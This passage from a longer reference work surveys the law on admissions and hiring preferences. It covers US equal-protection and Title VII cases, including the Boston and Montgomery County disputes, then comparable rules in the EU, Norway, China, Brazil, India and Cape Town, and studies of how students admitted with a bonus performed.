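The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). The legislature knew the preference would hurt women, but the Court held that a neutral law violates the Equal Protection Clause only if lawmakers chose it at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its harm to a group.

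This test also applies to points for low income or for the school an applicant attended. Judges look for a discriminatory purpose in the kinds of evidence that the Supreme Court listed in *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), including a rule's effects, its history and what officials said about it. If a city adopts income points to help poor pupils, the points should pass even if the city knows they will also change the racial mix. Cases are harder when officials chose income or neighborhood in order to change the racial mix.

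### The Boston suits

Boston's exam schools have produced several such cases. In the 1970s, a court desegregating the city's schools required the exam schools to reserve 35% of places for Black and Hispanic pupils. The city kept the reserve after the requirement ended in 1987, until a rejected white applicant won a court order in 1996. In 1998, a court struck down a second plan, which filled half the places under racial guidelines. The Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence's *Complaint* (2025) recounts this history to argue that the city's later, neutral plans pursue the same aim.

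The coalition, a parents' group, first sued over the plan for pupils entering in 2021. The city dropped the entrance exam for that year, gave 20% of the places to the pupils with the best grades citywide, and divided the rest among ZIP codes based on how many school-age children lived in each. Black pupils' share of invitations rose from 14% to 23%, and Asian pupils' share fell from 21% to 18%, according to the Dorchester Reporter.

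The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to block the plan. It saw no likely reason a city couldn't prefer neutral criteria that cause "underrepresented races to be less underrepresented", as Education Week (2021) quotes the ruling. Judge William Young later found that three of the seven school committee members harbored some racial animus. The coalition still lost, because white and Asian pupils kept a larger share of places than their share of the city's school-age children. The First Circuit ruled for the city again in 2023, holding that a district may make racial diversity a goal of a neutral plan, as Vaznis reported in *Appeals court upholds legality of Boston’s temporary exam school admission policy*.

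In December 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Walsh (2024) reported in *High Court Won’t Review School Admissions Policy That Sought to Boost Diversity*. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed, partly because the city had already replaced the plan. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented. Alito argued that a policy that lowers one race's chances and raises another's is itself evidence of discriminatory intent.

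The coalition sued again in July 2025, this time over the socioeconomic tiers that replaced the ZIP codes. Its members include the parents of a white applicant who scored 97.12 with no bonus points and missed Boston Latin School by less than 0.3 points. The coalition claims that the tiers reduced white pupils' share of invitations to below their share of applicants three years in a row. It couldn't show such a shortfall under the earlier plan.

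Judge Young dismissed this suit too, in March 2026. He compared the invitations with the school-age population rather than with the applicants, and found no disparate impact on white and Asian pupils overall. According to LCW's *Court Dismisses Challenge to Boston Exam School Admissions Policy* (2026), he based the decision entirely on the First Circuit's earlier ruling. The coalition appealed. In August 2026, Black, Latino and Asian community organizations that had joined the case filed a brief defending the policy, as Advancing Justice – AAJC's *US Court of Appeals Brief for Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence* (2026) reports. By then the city had ended the school points, but it still used the tiers.

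The choice of comparison can decide a case like this. Suppose a group makes up 45% of applicants and 20% of school-age children, and a new policy cuts its share of places from 50% to 35%. Its new share is 15 percentage points below its old share and 10 points below its share of applicants. But it is 15 points above its share of children, so by Judge Young's measure the policy has not harmed the group.

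### The case before the Supreme Court

In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a suit over admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The suit concerns within-group norming, with groups based on school poverty instead of race. The county turns each pupil's test score into a percentile among pupils at schools with similar poverty rates. Pupils at or above the 85th percentile who meet the other criteria enter a lottery for places.

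The Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) is the parents' request for the Supreme Court to hear their case. According to the petition, pupils at the lowest-poverty schools needed a mathematics score at the district's 93rd percentile to enter the lottery for the science schools, while pupils at the highest-poverty schools needed only the 60th. If scores follow a normal distribution, that gap is equivalent to a bonus of about 1.2 SD. The parents say Asian American pupils are concentrated at the low-poverty schools and the county designed its system to reduce their numbers at the science schools.

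Under an earlier version of the system, which ranked pupils instead of using a lottery, the Asian American share of invitations to one of the science schools fell from 45.6% to 31.5%. The parents described that version's norming as "effectively giving bonus points" to pupils at poorer schools. The trial judge at first let their suit go ahead because Asian American pupils' acceptance rates had fallen. She dismissed it after the county switched to the lottery. By then she was comparing Asian American pupils' share of places with their share of applicants, and the share of places was higher.

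The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replies that norming affects only who enters the lottery, and that officials introduced the lottery because the pandemic made an in-person exam impossible. It also says the trial judge considered the evidence of intent and found it insufficient. The parents answer that the lottery is just the successor to the earlier system, whose supporters on the board had openly sought a different racial mix.

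The Court will decide whether parents must show that a policy disproportionately harmed the targeted racial group before judges may consider evidence of intent. The parents argue that appeals courts disagree about this.

| Appeals court | Policy | Must the group's share fall below a benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| First Circuit (Boston) | Places by ZIP code, later by socioeconomic tier | Yes |
| Second Circuit (New York City) | Expanded entry route for low-income pupils | No |
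| Third Circuit (Philadelphia) | Lottery with priority for some ZIP codes | No |
| Fourth Circuit (Fairfax County, Virginia) | Points for pupils from low-income families or under-represented schools | Yes, below its share of applicants |
| Fourth Circuit (Montgomery County) | Norming by school poverty, then a lottery | Yes, below its share of applicants |

In the New York case, the number of Asian American pupils admitted rose in some years after the change. The Second Circuit still let the suit continue, reasoning that a racially motivated policy can exclude individuals even if it doesn't reduce their group's total. The Montgomery County board denies that the courts are really split. It argues that all these courts require some disparate impact and that its own policy would survive in any of them.

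The parents' lawyers say that the Fourth Circuit's rule lets a government "set specific racial targets, hit them" and avoid any inquiry into its motives (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Their point has some force, because a policy that reaches exact racial parity among applicants can never fail under that rule, whatever its purpose. But Derek Black, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Chalkbeat that Philadelphia's policy was race-neutral because the city admitted "not a single student" on the basis of race (*Appeals court*, 2026). He thinks wanting a more balanced intake isn't enough to make such a policy discriminatory.

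Richard Kahlenberg, who has long argued for socioeconomic preferences instead of racial ones, told the ABA Journal that banning race-neutral plans because diversity was one of their goals would be "a disaster". Such a ban could affect 171 school districts that consider pupils' economic background. He also defends socioeconomic preferences on merit, because a selector can judge talent better from a score when they know what obstacles the pupil faced.

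The Court should rule by the end of June 2027, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*. A win for the parents would return the case to the lower courts and make officials' motives easier to challenge. That wouldn't by itself make points for poverty illegal, but a district with a documented economic reason for its points would be safer than one whose records discuss racial shares.

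### Correcting a model before using it

Employers face a conflict that schools mostly don't, because Title VII penalizes both unexplained group gaps and the most direct ways of closing them. The Supreme Court created the first kind of liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), when it ruled that a power company couldn't require a diploma and test scores that shut out Black workers unless these measured ability to do the job. The company's lack of discriminatory intent was no defense. The EEOC has explained that the employer must prove that a practice with a substantial impact is job-related. Even if the employer proves this, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

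Gottfredson argues in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* that employers often face legal risk whether or not they remove a difference in selection rates. As long as groups differ in job-related skills, a valid and unbiased test will usually select them at different rates, and often only an illegal racial preference would remove the difference. Employers can defend such a test by showing that it is job-related, but validating it costs money, and they can't be sure how a court will judge it.

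Desai and colleagues give an example from 2020, when Microsoft announced that it would double the number of Black managers and senior staff in the United States by 2025. The Labor Department wrote to ask whether the plan was discriminatory. At about the same time, the department announced a $3 million settlement with Microsoft over hiring disparities that affected Asian applicants.

Some lawyers think developers may be able to reduce disparity legally by changing a scoring model before anyone applies. A developer might drop an input that widens the gap without improving predictions, train the model on a better measure of performance, or pick the model with the smallest gap among several equally accurate ones. As with re-weighting, the software then scores everyone by the same formula without using their race. *Ricci* supports this approach because it lets employers consider fairness when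 they design a test. So does the last step of a disparate-impact case, which would make little sense if employers couldn't look for alternatives with less impact.

Jason Bent, a law professor, concluded in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that the law allows developers some room to consider race when they design fair algorithms. Pauline Kim went further in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that many such steps aren't disparate treatment and so need no special justification. For instance, removing a biased input isn't disparate treatment because it gives nobody a preference.

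The main reply is that a model can discriminate without using race as an input. For example, a model that adds 6 points for a neighborhood where most of group B lives could give almost the same bonus as one that adds points for being in group B. If a developer chooses a formula because it selects more people of one race, that choice may meet *Feeney*'s test for intent. Opponents of proxies in school admissions make the same argument, and both sides can cite *Students for Fair Admissions*, where the Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

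A stricter reading of section 106 would also prohibit a model trained to equalize selection rates by race, because the training would count as altering the results of a test. The counterargument is that no results exist to alter until someone takes the test. That argument is weaker if an employer retrains the model every year after looking at the previous year's selections by race, although retraining doesn't change those earlier selections.

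The reason for the change therefore matters as much as its timing. An employer who removes an input because it doesn't predict performance can defend the decision without mentioning race, but one who gives up accuracy to reach a racial target can't. The Chilean engineering study's re-weighted scores also gave up accuracy, since they lowered predicted grades to narrow the gaps.

Desai and colleagues suggest another approach, in which software would record how uncertain each candidate's score is and rank two people only when the evidence clearly separates them. In the ten-candidate example, the candidates with 81 and 78 might count as indistinguishable, so the employer would need another basis for choosing between them. This fits the law best if the margin of error is the same for everyone. If the software assumed a wider margin for one race, it would again be treating applicants' scores differently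 by race.

### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the federal government has acted against both disparate-impact liability and group preferences. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 order that required federal contractors to run affirmative action programs. In April his Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The EEOC then told its staff to close the disparate-impact complaints they were investigating.

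In December 2025 the Justice Department also repealed its Title VI regulations on disparate impact, which had covered organizations that receive its grants. The June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's testing guidelines and the commission's vote to rescind them extended the policy to hiring.

None of these steps repealed Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to explicitly cover disparate impact. Workers can still sue employers, and a later administration could resume enforcement. Schools are different because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Without federal enforcement, a school whose test excludes a racial group faces little federal pressure to change it.

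Meanwhile, a unanimous Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups need no more evidence to bring a Title VII claim than anyone else. This made it easier for them to sue where lower courts had also required them to show special background circumstances.

The administration's position on proxies is stricter than the case law. In a February 2025 letter, the Education Department told schools that using non-racial information as a proxy for race is illegal, whether they do it person by person or by a general rule. A federal judge in Maryland struck down the letter in August 2025 because the department hadn't followed the required procedures. In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent similar guidance to federal agencies. Her examples of unlawful proxies include recruiting from places or institutions chosen mainly for their racial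 makeup. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but in it Bondi warns organizations that they could lose federal grants.

The Education Department has applied this view to bonus points. In May 2025 it opened a civil rights investigation into the Fairfax County policy, which the Fourth Circuit had upheld two years earlier. According to the Dorchester Reporter, Education Secretary Linda McMahon thought the policy seemed to break the law and to conflict with judging students on merit. The government has also sought admissions records from universities. Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Harvard Admissions Data Suit For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the suit for Harvard's records for now because officials hadn't taken certain steps the law requires before suing.

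These disputes make testing a bonus legally risky. A district that simulates how income points would change each race's share of places, as Boston did, learns whether the policy would harm any group, but challengers can use the records as evidence of a racial purpose. An employer who avoids creating such records may not discover a disparate impact until a rejected applicant sues. It is safer to set an economic or job-related goal first, choose the points to meet it, and use the racial figures only to check for harm.

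## Checking the law in other countries that use or limit group points

Some countries' national admission rules give certain groups a few extra points, while other countries forbid such points. The table shows the rules as of the end of 2026.

| Place | Who gets the preference | Form and size | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The under-represented sex, in jobs | Choice between equally qualified candidates, with individual review | A bonus that lifts weaker candidates is illegal |
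| Norway | The under-represented sex on 32 degree programs | 1 or 2 points on a grade scale that ends at 60 | Reserves replace the points from the 2027 admission |
| China | Ethnic minority pupils, mostly from listed areas | Usually up to 20 points on an exam marked out of 750 | Provinces have been cutting and narrowing the points |
| Brazil | Public-school, low-income, Black, brown, Indigenous and other applicants | Reserve of half the places at federal universities | The reserve is secure, but regional bonuses have lost in court |
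| India | Disadvantaged castes and tribes, and poorer applicants from other groups | Reserves of 15%, 7.5%, 27% and 10% | Courts are still settling how to handle empty places |
| University of Cape Town | Applicants from weaker schools and less educated families | Score raised by up to 10% | In use since 2016 |

### Ties and automatic preference in the European Union

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set limits on preferences for protected groups in four cases about jobs. None involved bonus points, but the reasoning applies to them.

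*Kalanke* (1995) concerned a rule in the German state of Bremen that gave a woman priority over an equally qualified man wherever women made up less than half the staff. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law didn't allow absolute and unconditional priority, even as a tie-breaker. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia because that rule let the man be chosen if his individual circumstances outweighed the preference for the woman. *Georg Badeck and Others* (2000), a case from Hesse, confirmed that a preference is lawful if it isn't automatic and the employer considers each candidate's circumstances.

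*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned candidates with unequal qualifications. The University of Gothenburg had appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist to a chair, although its selection board ranked Leif Anderson higher. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* describes the Swedish rule behind the appointment. A sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex was chosen automatically, unless the gap in merit was so large that the appointment would no longer be objective. The European Court of Justice struck the rule down. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice Case C-407/98* (2000), states that women can't have automatic preference based solely on sex if their objectively assessed qualifications aren't equal to the men's.

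A fixed bonus based on sex works much like the Swedish rule. In the ten-candidate example, the 6-point bonus automatically selects the B candidate with 78 over the A candidate with 81, without considering either person's circumstances. Both the bonus and the Swedish rule limit how large a gap they can overcome, and stating that limit in points instead of vaguer words wouldn't make the preference less automatic. Even a half-point bonus on a whole-number scale, which only breaks ties, would fail under *Kalanke* unless someone reviewed the tied candidates individually.

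In *Abrahamsson*, the Court accepted a preference between candidates whose merits are "substantially equivalent", so an employer could argue that scores of 81 and 78 are equivalent on a test with a large margin of error. It is uncertain how far this argument extends. British law, which dates from the country's EU membership, allows a preference only between equally qualified candidates. A police force in Cheshire tried to meet that condition by treating all 127 applicants who passed its assessment as equal. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom it had rejected.

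The EU's sex-equality directive also covers vocational training, and the EU's Court of Justice has treated most university study as vocational training. Swedish courts reached similar results under national law. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled against Uppsala University, which had reserved 30 places on its law program for applicants whose parents were both born abroad. An appeal court later ruled against a veterinary program that had used a lottery weighted toward men to choose among applicants with top grades. The government then removed sex as a ground for preference in admissions.

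In the Netherlands, Delft University of Technology wanted to reserve 30% of the places on its aerospace engineering degree for women. The national human rights institute supported the idea and advised the government to find a legal way to allow it. In October 2026, education minister Rianne Letschert refused to change the law (Bergshoeff, 2026, *Minister*). The ministry feared that allowing this preference would lead to endless arguments over which other groups deserved one. Men, for instance, are scarce on dental hygiene programs.

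None of these cases restricts points for low income, such as those in Paris, because EU discrimination law doesn't cover income. An income rule could still be indirect discrimination if it disadvantaged a protected group without a good reason.

### Norway's gender points

Norway isn't in the EU, but it has agreed to apply the same sex-equality rules through the European Economic Area. In 2003 the court that enforces this agreement ruled against Norway because the University of Oslo had reserved some academic posts for women. Norwegian universities have continued to add gender points in admissions. Norway's equality ombud (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet) said in its 2025 response to a government proposal, *Høringssvar til Forslag til ny forskrift om høgare utdanning*, that it knows of no other European country that does this.

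The education ministry (Kunnskapsdepartementet) lists the programs and points in its circular *F-01-25 Forskrift om opptak til høgare utdanning* (2025). For 2026–27, women get 2 points for 20 programs, all at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and mostly in engineering and computing. Men get 1 point for four psychology programs and 2 for eight others, including nursing, veterinary medicine and child welfare.

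Applicants' grade points are their average grade, on a scale from 1 to 6, multiplied by 10. A school certificate normally has about 25 grades, so a 2-point bonus adds as much as raising five of them by one grade each. Applicants of either sex can also earn 2 points for completing military service.

A university needs the ministry's approval to grant the points. It first has to find out why one sex is under-represented, make a plan and try other measures. The ministry can approve points only if those measures fail, and only for a program with a particularly large imbalance and competition for places. The ministry acknowledges that people may see it as unfair when an applicant with gender points displaces someone with better grades.

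Norway's points were originally for women in technical subjects. In 2017 the universities of Oslo and Bergen asked to reserve 30% of their psychology places for men, but the ministry refused, according to The Nordic Page's *Norwegian Universities Want Equality For Men* (2017). Later that year, ahead of a new discrimination act, NTNU announced points for men in programs dominated by women.

The ministry has since reversed its position on reserves. In Kunnskapsdepartementet's *F-02-24 Forskrift om opptak til høgare utdanning* (2024), it approved gender points for a final period of at most two years. Under a regulation that takes effect on January 1, 2027, universities can apply for reserves instead. Reserves can formally be for either sex, but most of the requests are for men. Nineteen programs at nine universities applied for places for men only (Berge, 2026, *19 studier vil ha flere menn*).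 According to Bryant (2026), in *Norway will allow university gender quotas amid a shortage of men*, men could take these places regardless of grades.

The University of Oslo wants men to have at least 20% of its criminology places. In recent years, about 10% of the students have been men. If too few men apply, other applicants get the unfilled places. Закон і Бізнес's *Чоловікам резервуватимуть місця в університетах* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the scheme, adds that the ministry was due to answer the applications before Christmas.

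A reserve like this doesn't aim at parity as this reference defines it. According to the ministry's circular, the balance of the sexes on a program often matches the balance among its applicants. Suppose 100 men and 900 women apply for 200 criminology places, and both sexes have a selection rate of 20%. Men then get 20 places, or 10%. Reserving 20% of the places for men gives them 40, which doubles their selection rate to 40% and cuts the women's to 17.8%. This makes the class more balanced but creates a large disparity in selection rates.

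The ombud doubts that the reserves comply with the EU directive or Norway's equality act, since some of the best-qualified applicants would lose places because of their sex. The ombud also objected that the government had run no simulations, and recommended trying the reserves on a few programs first. A reserve seems legally riskier than the points it replaces, because a 2-point bonus never lets anyone pass an applicant who is more than 2 points ahead. In the government's favor, the Court of Justice in *Badeck* accepted a rule that gave women at least half the places in some kinds of job training. The court distinguished training places from jobs, and men could train elsewhere.

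Other critics doubt that the reserves will achieve much. Times Higher Education's *Norway’s male student quotas on female-heavy courses ‘illogical’* (2026) reports complaints that universities are applying the reserves inconsistently and that the gender balance may hardly change. In *Høring om ny forskrift om opptak til høyere utdanning*, the engineers' union NITO opposed switching from points to reserves in engineering. It sees the main problem there as too few women applying, and neither points nor reserves can select women who don't apply.

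### Minority points in China's entrance exam

China uses bonus points on a far larger scale. Ethnic minority pupils can get extra points in the national college entrance examination, which most provinces mark out of 750. Each province sets its own amounts under national rules, which generally limit the bonus to 20 points. Pupils who qualify on several grounds, such as belonging to a minority and having a parent who died in the line of duty, get only the largest bonus. This rule prevents the double counting that made the combined bonuses in the 1,000-pupil example too large.

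The government has narrowed the system since 2014, when the education ministry and other agencies abolished bonuses for sports and academic competitions. Officials worried that some families were getting these bonuses by fraud. The government kept points for minorities, but the national rules direct them to pupils from border, mountain and pastoral areas and places where minorities are concentrated. Several provinces have since lowered the points in stages or required pupils to live and attend school in a listed area. Eligibility therefore increasingly depends on both ethnicity and local disadvantage, rather than ethnicity alone.

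The largest reported cut was in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live. In 2017 the bonus for pupils with two minority parents fell from 50 points to 15, while pupils with one Han Chinese and one minority parent got 20. Disadvantage would be little reason to give pupils from mixed families the larger bonus, so the change looks more like an incentive for mixed marriage than a correction of a score gap.

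### Brazil's reserves and regional bonuses

Brazilian universities tried bonus points before the country adopted reserved places. Starting with its 2005 admissions, the University of Campinas, a state university in São Paulo, added 30 points to the scores of applicants from public high schools, and 10 more if they were Black, brown or Indigenous. Scores had a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, so the full 40-point bonus was 0.4 SD. The university later increased the points and then added reserved places.

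In Brazil, a 2012 law requires federal universities to reserve half their places for applicants who attended public high schools. Half of those reserved places go to low-income applicants. Within both the low-income half and the other half, the law sets shares for Black, brown and Indigenous applicants based on the state's population. A 2023 amendment requires universities to consider everyone for the open places first, so applicants who win an open place don't use up a reserved one.

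Brazil's highest court, the Supreme Federal Court, unanimously upheld racial reserves at the University of Brasília in 2012, but it has been much less tolerant of preferences for local people. In 2020 it struck down a Federal District law that reserved 40% of places at the district's public university for pupils from local public schools. In 2024 one of its panels applied similar reasoning to the Federal University of Maranhão, which added 20% to local applicants' scores. The constitution forbids governments from creating distinctions between Brazilians, and the judges did not think that where applicants went to school reliably identified disadvantage.

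The case for regional bonuses is strongest in medicine. Applicants anywhere in Brazil can use their national exam score to enter a university in a poor state, and many leave after they graduate. But a percentage bonus adds the most points to the highest scores, so it has an especially large effect in the most competitive programs. With 20% added, a local applicant who scored 700 would have 840 and beat an outsider with 830.

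### Reserves with a score limit in India

India mainly uses reserved places. Central government institutions reserve 15% of places for Scheduled Castes (groups once treated as "untouchable"), 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for Other Backward Classes (OBCs), which are other disadvantaged castes. Since 2019 they have reserved another 10% for poorer applicants from outside these groups. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that selectors must fill the open places first, by score alone.

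The Court has also limited how far the cut-off for OBC applicants can fall below the general one. In 2008 it said the gap should be at most 10 marks out of 100, and later that year it put the limit at 10%. It didn't specify which cut-off it meant, and *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India* (Aygün and Turhan, 2026) traces the confusion that followed. Many Chinese cities have a similar limit for reserved high-school places.

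Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi based the minimum score for OBC applicants on the score of the last person admitted to an open place. If that score was 80, an OBC applicant needed 72. As a result, many OBC places went unfilled, and the university gave them to other applicants.

If the cut-off includes those converted places, the rule can contradict itself. Suppose that one OBC place is empty and the best remaining OBC applicant has 71. The university gives the place to a general applicant with 78. The cut-off falls from 80 to 78, which lowers the OBC minimum to 70.2, so the applicant with 71 now qualifies for that place. If the university takes the place back, the cut-off returns to 80 and the OBC applicant no longer qualifies. Aygün and Turhan prove that no procedure can always satisfy the Court's requirements under this reading.

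In *P.V. Indiresan* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected the university's method as "arbitrary and discriminatory" because applicants couldn't know the standard before they applied. The 10% applies to the minimum qualifying mark that an institution announces in advance. If that mark is 50 for open places, it can be 45 for OBC applicants, and the applicant with 71 gets the place. An empty place goes to someone else only when no qualified OBC applicant remains. The Delhi High Court discussed this rule again in May 2026.

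Aygün and Turhan also compare ways of reassigning the empty places. Filling them after all the other open and reserved places gives the strongest selected set in the family of methods they study.

### Scaling scores by disadvantage in Cape Town

Since its 2016 intake, the University of Cape Town, in South Africa, has raised applicants' scores by a disadvantage factor of between 0 and 10%. It calculates the factor from information such as the quality of the applicant's school and the parents' education. An applicant with 450 points and a factor of 10% gets 495. Like the continuous bonus recommended for Paris, the factor avoids sudden jumps. But the university selects only some of its students this way, and also uses raw scores and racial targets. The South African constitution expressly permits measures to advance people whom unfair discrimination has disadvantaged.

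### Features that courts and legislators object to

Judges disagree most about whether a preference may decide the outcome automatically. The European Court objects to preferences that do so without individual review, as the US Supreme Court did in *Gratz*. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, faulted a university for using a standard that was too unpredictable. A published fixed bonus is predictable but allows little individual review.

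Legislators and ministries have been more willing than judges to solve the problem by limiting the size of the bonus. China caps the bonus at 20 points and Norway gives 2, which reassures applicants that a preference can't overcome a large difference in scores. In *Abrahamsson*, the court rejected a rule even though it limited how large the difference in merit could be.

Norway's equality act requires a preference to stop once it has achieved its purpose, and the ministry approved the points for two years at a time. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court treated racial reserves as legitimate for as long as the exclusion they address persists, and the 2012 law provides for periodic review. India's caste reserves have lasted for more than seventy years, and courts have focused on how institutions apply them rather than when they should end.

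The trait a bonus is based on matters legally even when the bonus is small. In 2024 an Indian high court struck down a Haryana state rule that gave the state's residents up to 5 extra marks on socioeconomic grounds when they applied for government jobs. The Supreme Court refused to hear the state's appeal. Like Maranhão's bonus, the marks depended partly on where people lived.

A selector also needs a way to verify the trait. In 2023 Norwegian media reported that applicants had changed their legal gender to get into a competitive NTNU program, and the ombud warned that reserved places could lead to more such cases. Many Brazilian universities use committees that look at applicants in person or on video to decide whether to accept their claim to be Black or brown. The committees deter false claims, but they can reject people who sincerely identify with the group.

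## Following what happens after selection

A selector who keeps a bonus for several years can learn things that simulations on past applicants can't show, such as how people selected because of the bonus perform and whether later applicants prepare or apply differently. Comparing everyone who received the bonus with everyone who didn't is a poor way to measure its effect, because many recipients, like the B candidate with 83 in the ten-candidate example, would have been selected without it.

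The selector can also identify who gained or lost a place because of the bonus by ranking the same applicants again without it, as researchers did in Paris. This requires keeping everyone's raw scores, including those of rejected applicants. The selector also needs a way to find out later where the displaced applicants went.

### Who gained and lost places at Campinas

Estevan, Gall and Morin (2017), in *Redistribution without distortion*, used this method to study the 2005 intake at the University of Campinas, the first admitted under its bonus policy. Applicants who had attended only public high schools received 30 points (0.3 SD), and those who were also Black, brown or Indigenous received 40. Applicants compete for a particular degree program in a two-round exam. About 30% reach the second round, where the bonus applied, and about one applicant in ten wins a place.

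The bonus changed who received 268 of the 2,934 places, or 9.1%. Of the 692 bonus recipients who got places in the first round of offers, 61% would have got them without the bonus.

| | Gained a place because of the bonus | Lost a place because of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 268 | 268 |
| From private schools | 3 | 259 |
| Mother has a university degree | 25% | 53% |
| Father has a middle-to-top or top occupation | 23% | 55% |

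The two groups had similar scores on the national school-leaving exam, although the displaced applicants had done better on the university's own exam. The bonus may therefore have offset an advantage that private schools give in preparing for the university's exam. Estevan and colleagues had no university grades, so they couldn't check whether the two groups would have done equally well as students.

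They also compared admission rates in 2004 and 2005 for applicants with similar exam scores, family backgrounds and choices of program. Before the bonus, white applicants from public schools were 1.4 percentage points less likely to get in than white applicants from private schools, and afterward they were 1.4 points more likely. Black, brown and Indigenous applicants from private schools, who received no bonus points, lost 1.6 percentage points relative to white private-school applicants. A selector who recorded only the public-school share would have missed this loss.

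A simulation on the 2004 applicants predicted that the bonus would change 247 places, close to the real figure. But a bonus at one university can draw students away from another, and most Campinas applicants also apply to the University of São Paulo. In the programs that both universities offered, the combined number of public-school students stayed about the same, because São Paulo lost about as many as Campinas gained. Across all programs the combined number rose, although Estevan and colleagues couldn't rule out that it was already rising for other reasons.

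### Grades and graduation

Campinas had based its bonus on its own student records. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Limits challenged*, public-school students who entered between 1994 and 1997 did better at the university than private-school students with similar entrance scores. Marques (2016), in *Para ampliar a porta de entrada*, adds that the entrance exam predicted performance in the first year but not in the rest of the degree. Many public-school students who had taken the last places finished the degree higher in the class rankings. By Cleary's standard, the exam was biased against public-school students, and a bonus of the right size would improve the selection. But these students had all got in without a bonus.

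The first students to receive the bonus also kept up with their classmates. Kassab (2006), in *Alunos da escola pública têm melhor desempenho*, reports that they did better than their classmates in 31 of 56 programs in 2005. Bonus students would lead in at least 31 programs about a quarter of the time if the two groups were equally good, so the result fits equal performance better than superior performance. Equal performance is still notable, because public-school entrants had the higher average entrance score in only four programs. At the University of São Paulo, which added 3% to public-school applicants' scores, recipients averaged 6.3 in 2007 and other students averaged 6.2.

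These averages are weak evidence of how the students who needed the points performed. Suppose that 39% of recipients needed the bonus, as at Campinas, and that their grades were half an SD below their classmates', while the other recipients' grades matched their classmates'. The average for all recipients would be 0.19 SD below their classmates', a difference that is easy to miss in a program with 30 students.

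The Federal University of Minas Gerais used larger bonuses from 2009 to 2012, adding 10% to the scores of applicants who had spent at least seven years in public schools, or 15% if they were also Black or brown. In *Desempenho acadêmico dos estudantes da UFMG*, Golgher, Amaral and Neves analyzed about 28,000 semester averages from students in their first four semesters. They compared students of the same sex, age and marital status in the same program, but didn't adjust for family background or schooling because they wanted to know whether recipients kept up despite their disadvantages.

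Overall, bonus recipients earned grades similar to other students'. Those with the 15% bonus scored 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale in the exact sciences and 0.11 points lower in biology and health programs. In the most competitive biology and health programs, they scored 0.15 points lower. Golgher and colleagues made many such comparisons using a lenient significance test, so chance may explain some of the differences.

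They also found that recipients from federal high schools, which prepare students much better than state ones, earned clearly higher grades than private-school students. They suggest excluding federal-school students from future bonuses. A bonus for attending any public school also goes to some students who are already well prepared.

There is less evidence on graduation. Golgher and colleagues cite an earlier study in which bonus recipients at Minas Gerais dropped out less often than other students, but four semesters of records are too few to show who graduated. Students who drop out less often can also have lower grades. The University of Brasília reserved 20% of its places for Black and mixed-race applicants, and Pesquisa FAPESP reports that 9% of these students dropped out in 2005, compared with 16% of others, although the students admitted to reserved places generally had lower grades.

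The Brazilian bonuses mostly affected applicants who were already near the cut-off. The findings from Brazil therefore don't contradict the poor results at the University of Chile's medical faculty, where priority students started much further behind.

### Falling test scores in Boston

Boston's review of its exam schools found that between 2019 and 2024, the share of pupils who met or exceeded expectations on the state's standardized test fell more among those admitted under the newer rules than among those admitted earlier. According to the Dorchester Reporter, the fall was steepest at Boston Latin Academy.

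Superintendent Mary Skipper attributed the falling scores to the pandemic, which disrupted learning across the city and the state. Pupils admitted under the new rules had also missed school in the years before they applied, so the effects of the rules and the pandemic are hard to separate. Skipper added that the number of pupils leaving the exam schools hadn't changed significantly.

Boston also changed its admission tests, tiers and grade weights over the same period, so even without the pandemic, a before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the effect of the bonus points from the effects of these changes. A school's results also fall when it admits pupils with lower earlier scores, even if it teaches them just as well.

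A more useful study would rank each year's applicants again without the points, as in the Campinas study. It would then compare the later progress of pupils who gained places with that of the pupils they displaced, adjusting for both groups' scores before admission. If both groups fell behind by the same amount, the pandemic would be the more likely cause.

A drop in applications can reflect tighter eligibility rules as well as less interest in applying. According to the Dorchester Reporter, applications from pupils outside the city's public schools fell 16% after 2021–22. Total applications fell 56% in a single year when the city tightened eligibility.

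### How a bonus can change effort

The benefit of studying harder depends on how much an extra point raises an applicant's chance of a place, and that increase is greatest for people who expect to score near the cut-off. Suppose luck on the day makes scores vary with an SD of 10. The table shows how a 3-point bonus changes the value of one extra point of preparation if the cut-off stays the same.

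| Expected score before the bonus | Gain in chance without the bonus | Gain in chance with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points below the cut-off | 2.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| 10 points above the cut-off | 2.4 percentage points | 1.7 percentage points |

The bonus gives weaker members of the favored group more reason to study and lets the strongest study less. Everyone else faces a higher cut-off, so the weaker candidates among them may give up, while the stronger ones have to work harder to be sure of selection.

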